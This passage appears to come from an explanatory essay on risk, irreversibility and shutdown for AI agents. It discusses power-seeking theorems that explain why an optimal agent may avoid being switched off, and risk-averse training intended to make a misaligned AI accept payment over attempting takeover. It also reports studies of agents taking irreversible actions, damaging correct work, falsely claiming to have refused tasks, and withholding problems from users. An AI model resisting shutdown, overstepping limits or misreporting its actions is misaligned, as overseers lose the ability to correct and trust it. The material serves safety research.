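Pooling helps because one player's heads offsets another's tails in the same round. If one player gets heads and the other tails, their joint wealth rises by 5%, whereas a lone player who gets one after the other loses 10%. If enough independent copies pool their wealth every round, maximising the group's expected wealth is close to maximising its growth, so risk neutrality is a sensible rule for each copy.

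The benefit disappears if one coin decides the result for everybody, because a thousand players then lose wealth as fast as one. Suppose instead that one coin decides some of the rounds for everybody and separate coins decide the rest. Three players lose wealth in a typical run if more than 23% of rounds are shared, and even an unlimited number do if more than 48% are. This matters for AI because copies of one model have the same weights and will tend to make the same mistakes.

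Pooling also fails if one copy's accident can destroy all the copies. If each of 100 copies has an independent 1% chance of causing such an accident in a given round, the group has a 37% chance of surviving that round. Adding more copies lowers that chance.

The same calculation applies to one agent working through many tasks. An agent that completes 99% of its tasks without a failure has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of completing 100 in a row. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be 99.9% reliable on each task for 100 tasks, and 99.99% reliable for 1,000. The 99% figure describes the agent well if a failure means one unhappy customer, but the chance of having no failures is more relevant if a failure means a deleted company database.

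Here too we need to know whether failures are independent. If 1% of deployed agents fail at everything and the rest never fail, average reliability is still 99%, but 99% of agents complete all 100 tasks. We can't distinguish this case from one with independent failures if a benchmark reports only the average success rate.

### Shutdown as an absorbing state

An agent may model shutdown, like destruction, as an absorbing state, one it can never leave. If the agent plans to avoid absorbing states, it may then plan to stay switched on.

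Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made this argument precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by asking what is optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or enter a building with three rooms, and can stay in any room for ever. If four different rewards per step are assigned at random to the three rooms and the shutdown state, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the assignments. An agent that maximises average reward therefore enters the building in the other three quarters. With 999 rooms, it does so 99.9% of the time. This does not require a desire to survive, because the highest reward is more likely to be in one of the rooms than in the shutdown state.

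They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the highest discounted value from s and R(s) is the reward for being there at the start, which the agent can't influence. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of ½. As γ approaches 1, the power of a hall with access to all three rooms approaches ¾, the expected maximum of three draws.

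The main theorem about shutdown covers agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. For γ close to 1, Turner and colleagues prove that actions that strictly increase power at γ = 1 still do so, but they only conjecture that optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources. Discounting can change whether an agent prefers shutdown. If shutdown gives a reward of 0.5 per step immediately, and the best room gives 0.9 per step but takes ten extra steps to reach, the agent prefers the room only if 0.9γ¹⁰ is above 0.5. This requires γ to be above about 0.94.

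The argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown depends on shutdown being irreversible. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their powers differ by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that is at most 0.01. The difference also vanishes as γ approaches 1 in any communicating MDP, since the best achievable average reward is then the same from every state. An agent that maximises average reward will still tend not to stay permanently in any one state, but it has no reason to avoid passing through one. Their example is a robot that may pause in the middle of a room without settling there.

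If operators always switched an agent back on, an average-reward maximiser would be indifferent to a temporary shutdown. A discounting agent might still prefer to avoid it. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.999, an agent that misses the next 1,000 steps loses 632 of its 1,000 points of total discounted reward. With γ = 0.99999, it loses only about 1% of the total, but that is still 995 points, so it would prevent the shutdown if it could do so without giving up any reward. Operators also often switch a system off in order to change it. If the agent comes back with a different reward function, there may be nothing left pursuing its old goals, which would make the shutdown irreversible by the standard of its original reward function.

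These results concern optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Counting all rearrangements of a reward function equally also ignores designers' efforts to choose good ones. Even in the model, seeking power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

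Giving the delivery robot a longer horizon makes it protect itself from being destroyed in a crowd. But it also gives the robot more reason to resist an operator who wants to turn it off for good, because destruction and permanent shutdown both count as the end of the run in the reward calculation.

### Training agents to be risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes making AI systems risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. A risk-averse system that turned out to have bad goals might accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a takeover.

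They recommend a bounded utility function, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars and α sets the degree of risk aversion. Take α = 0.01. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning an enormous fortune and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it what they promise. It prefers a promised payment of x if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

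which is true when x is above 100 ln 51, or about $393. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want 98% of whatever it could win by rebelling.

How easily an agent can be paid to cooperate depends mostly on whether its utility is bounded. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility would have $1 after a failed rebellion or a broken promise, and $10³⁰ after a successful rebellion. It would want about a quarter of the $10³⁰ to cooperate. An agent that maximises growth would therefore be almost as hard to pay off as a risk-neutral one, unless failure left it with exactly nothing.

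An AI that is too risk-averse, with α above about 0.07, would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. Forethought also acknowledges that the scheme fails if an AI is more confident of a successful takeover than of being paid, that outsiders could bribe the AI, and that training for caution might bring out other traits, such as timidity.

Copies complicate the proposal further. An agent with α = 0.01 values an even chance of $100 at about $38, so it would rather have a sure $40. But if two copies each take an independent gamble and agree to split the winnings, the gamble is worth about $44 to each, and both prefer it to the $40. Sharing risks can make a group of risk-averse agents behave more like a risk-neutral one. It wouldn't make a joint rebellion more attractive, though, because a rebellion succeeds or fails for all the copies together.

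#### Does the training carry over to high stakes?

Developers can't train an AI by offering it real chances to take over the world, so its caution has to generalise from small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained small models on low-stakes choices and tested them on hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the cooperative option about 2% of the time. The best methods raised this to around 70%, another to 52%, and direct manipulation of the model's internal activations to 39%.

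That is a large change, but a 70% rate isn't much protection if the choice recurs. If a model had an independent 70% chance of cooperating each time, it would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. Zhang and colleagues say the method isn't yet reliable enough to be a failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used a description of a risk-averse character instead of training on example gambles. They put the description in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained another copy to respond the same way without it. They then changed the test format, for instance by removing the menu of options or placing the decision inside a longer task. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. But for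 two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better, and the larger one was too cautious after character training whenever a gamble was close to the point of indifference.

The most consistent side effect was a stronger stated preference for immediate rewards, which appeared in all four models. This could undo some of the benefit, because an agent that cares less about the future has less reason to avoid a small risk of ruin on each trip, although it also has less reason to resist shutdown.

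Dhoot and colleagues also worry that an agent may drift towards risk neutrality if it treats its own choice as evidence about what its copies will do, since its decision then covers many independent gambles. This worry doesn't apply to an agent that cares about the combined payoff and has exactly the exponential utility function they aim for. As in Samuelson's series of bets, such an agent values n independent copies of a gamble at n times the value of one, so it is equally cautious about each gamble however many there are. The worry could apply to a trained model that only approximates that function.

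#### Averaging over the worst cases

Another group of methods trains language models to do well on the worst cases. Conditional value-at-risk is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained this way earned a higher average reward than the alternatives on the most difficult prompts. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose risk aversion users can adjust without retraining.

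If developers apply this measure to individual responses, it is still an ensemble average, but over a worse part of the ensemble. It doesn't account for how many responses the model will give. If each response has a 1% chance of a severe failure, at least one severe failure is nearly certain over 1,000 independent responses. To control that risk, developers would have to score whole runs during training.

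### Protecting options

A designer can also penalise an agent directly for closing off possibilities. Under a relative-reachability penalty, the agent loses reward for every state that it can no longer reach but could still have reached if it had done nothing. Suppose a robot can stand in any of ten places in a room that contains a vase. The vase is either intact or broken, so there are 20 possible states. Breaking the vase puts ten of them out of reach for good, so the robot is penalised for half of all states. The robot isn't penalised for moving a chair if it can move it back.

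Such a penalty gives the agent a reason to be careful even if nobody mentioned the vase. But it counts every state equally unless somebody assigns weights, so it doesn't distinguish breaking a vase from cooking an egg. If the designer compares the present with the starting state, rather than with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent also has a reason to stop other people from making irreversible changes. And because shutdown takes away all of the agent's options, a carelessly designed version would penalise the agent for allowing itself to be switched off.

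Recent work on AI agents mostly takes the simpler approach of checking each action before the agent carries it out. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse or compensate for a proposed one, and blocks the action if its score is too low. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, from those that only read data to those that nobody can take back, such as sending a message to outsiders. Of the 536 software tools for AI agents in their draft list, 115 are in the most irreversible class.

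They then replayed records of earlier agent runs to see when their system would have requested approval. In 29 runs, an attacker had manipulated the agent and they could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval before any change to data would have covered 18 of these actions. Their system also requires approval before an agent that has read data contacts an unapproved destination. It would have covered all 29, with nine extra requests over 1,209 harmless runs. It would have covered the additional 11 only because it treats a web visit as a possible leak.

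It is often hard to say whether an action is reversible. When one of the paper's authors reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the draft list. In tests with files, restoring a saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased changes someone else had made since. An action that is reversible at first can become hard to reverse as other people build on it.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or planner can't reduce the loss from an irreversible step that new instructions later make wrong, and that developers must change the tools or put off such steps. This is true once the agent has acted, but before then a better planner can recognise that more information is coming and wait, as in the example where waiting is worth 50 and acting now is worth 10. Asking for approval is one way to get that information, and is worthwhile if the expected loss it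 prevents is greater than the burden of asking.

Some evidence suggests that agents need this kind of check. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed again reduced unnecessary corrections by about 72%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused the task.

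*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gave agents incomplete search results, so that a request could refer to something they hadn't seen. One model sometimes went ahead with a cancellation after seeing only one page of results, and in 63% of those runs it mentioned the other possible match only afterwards. Some agents acted more often when the action was reversible, which is reasonable if somebody can correct a mistake. But in the version with one page of results, 11 of the 12 agents that took the reversible action told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs, so in the rest the user had no reason to undo the action.
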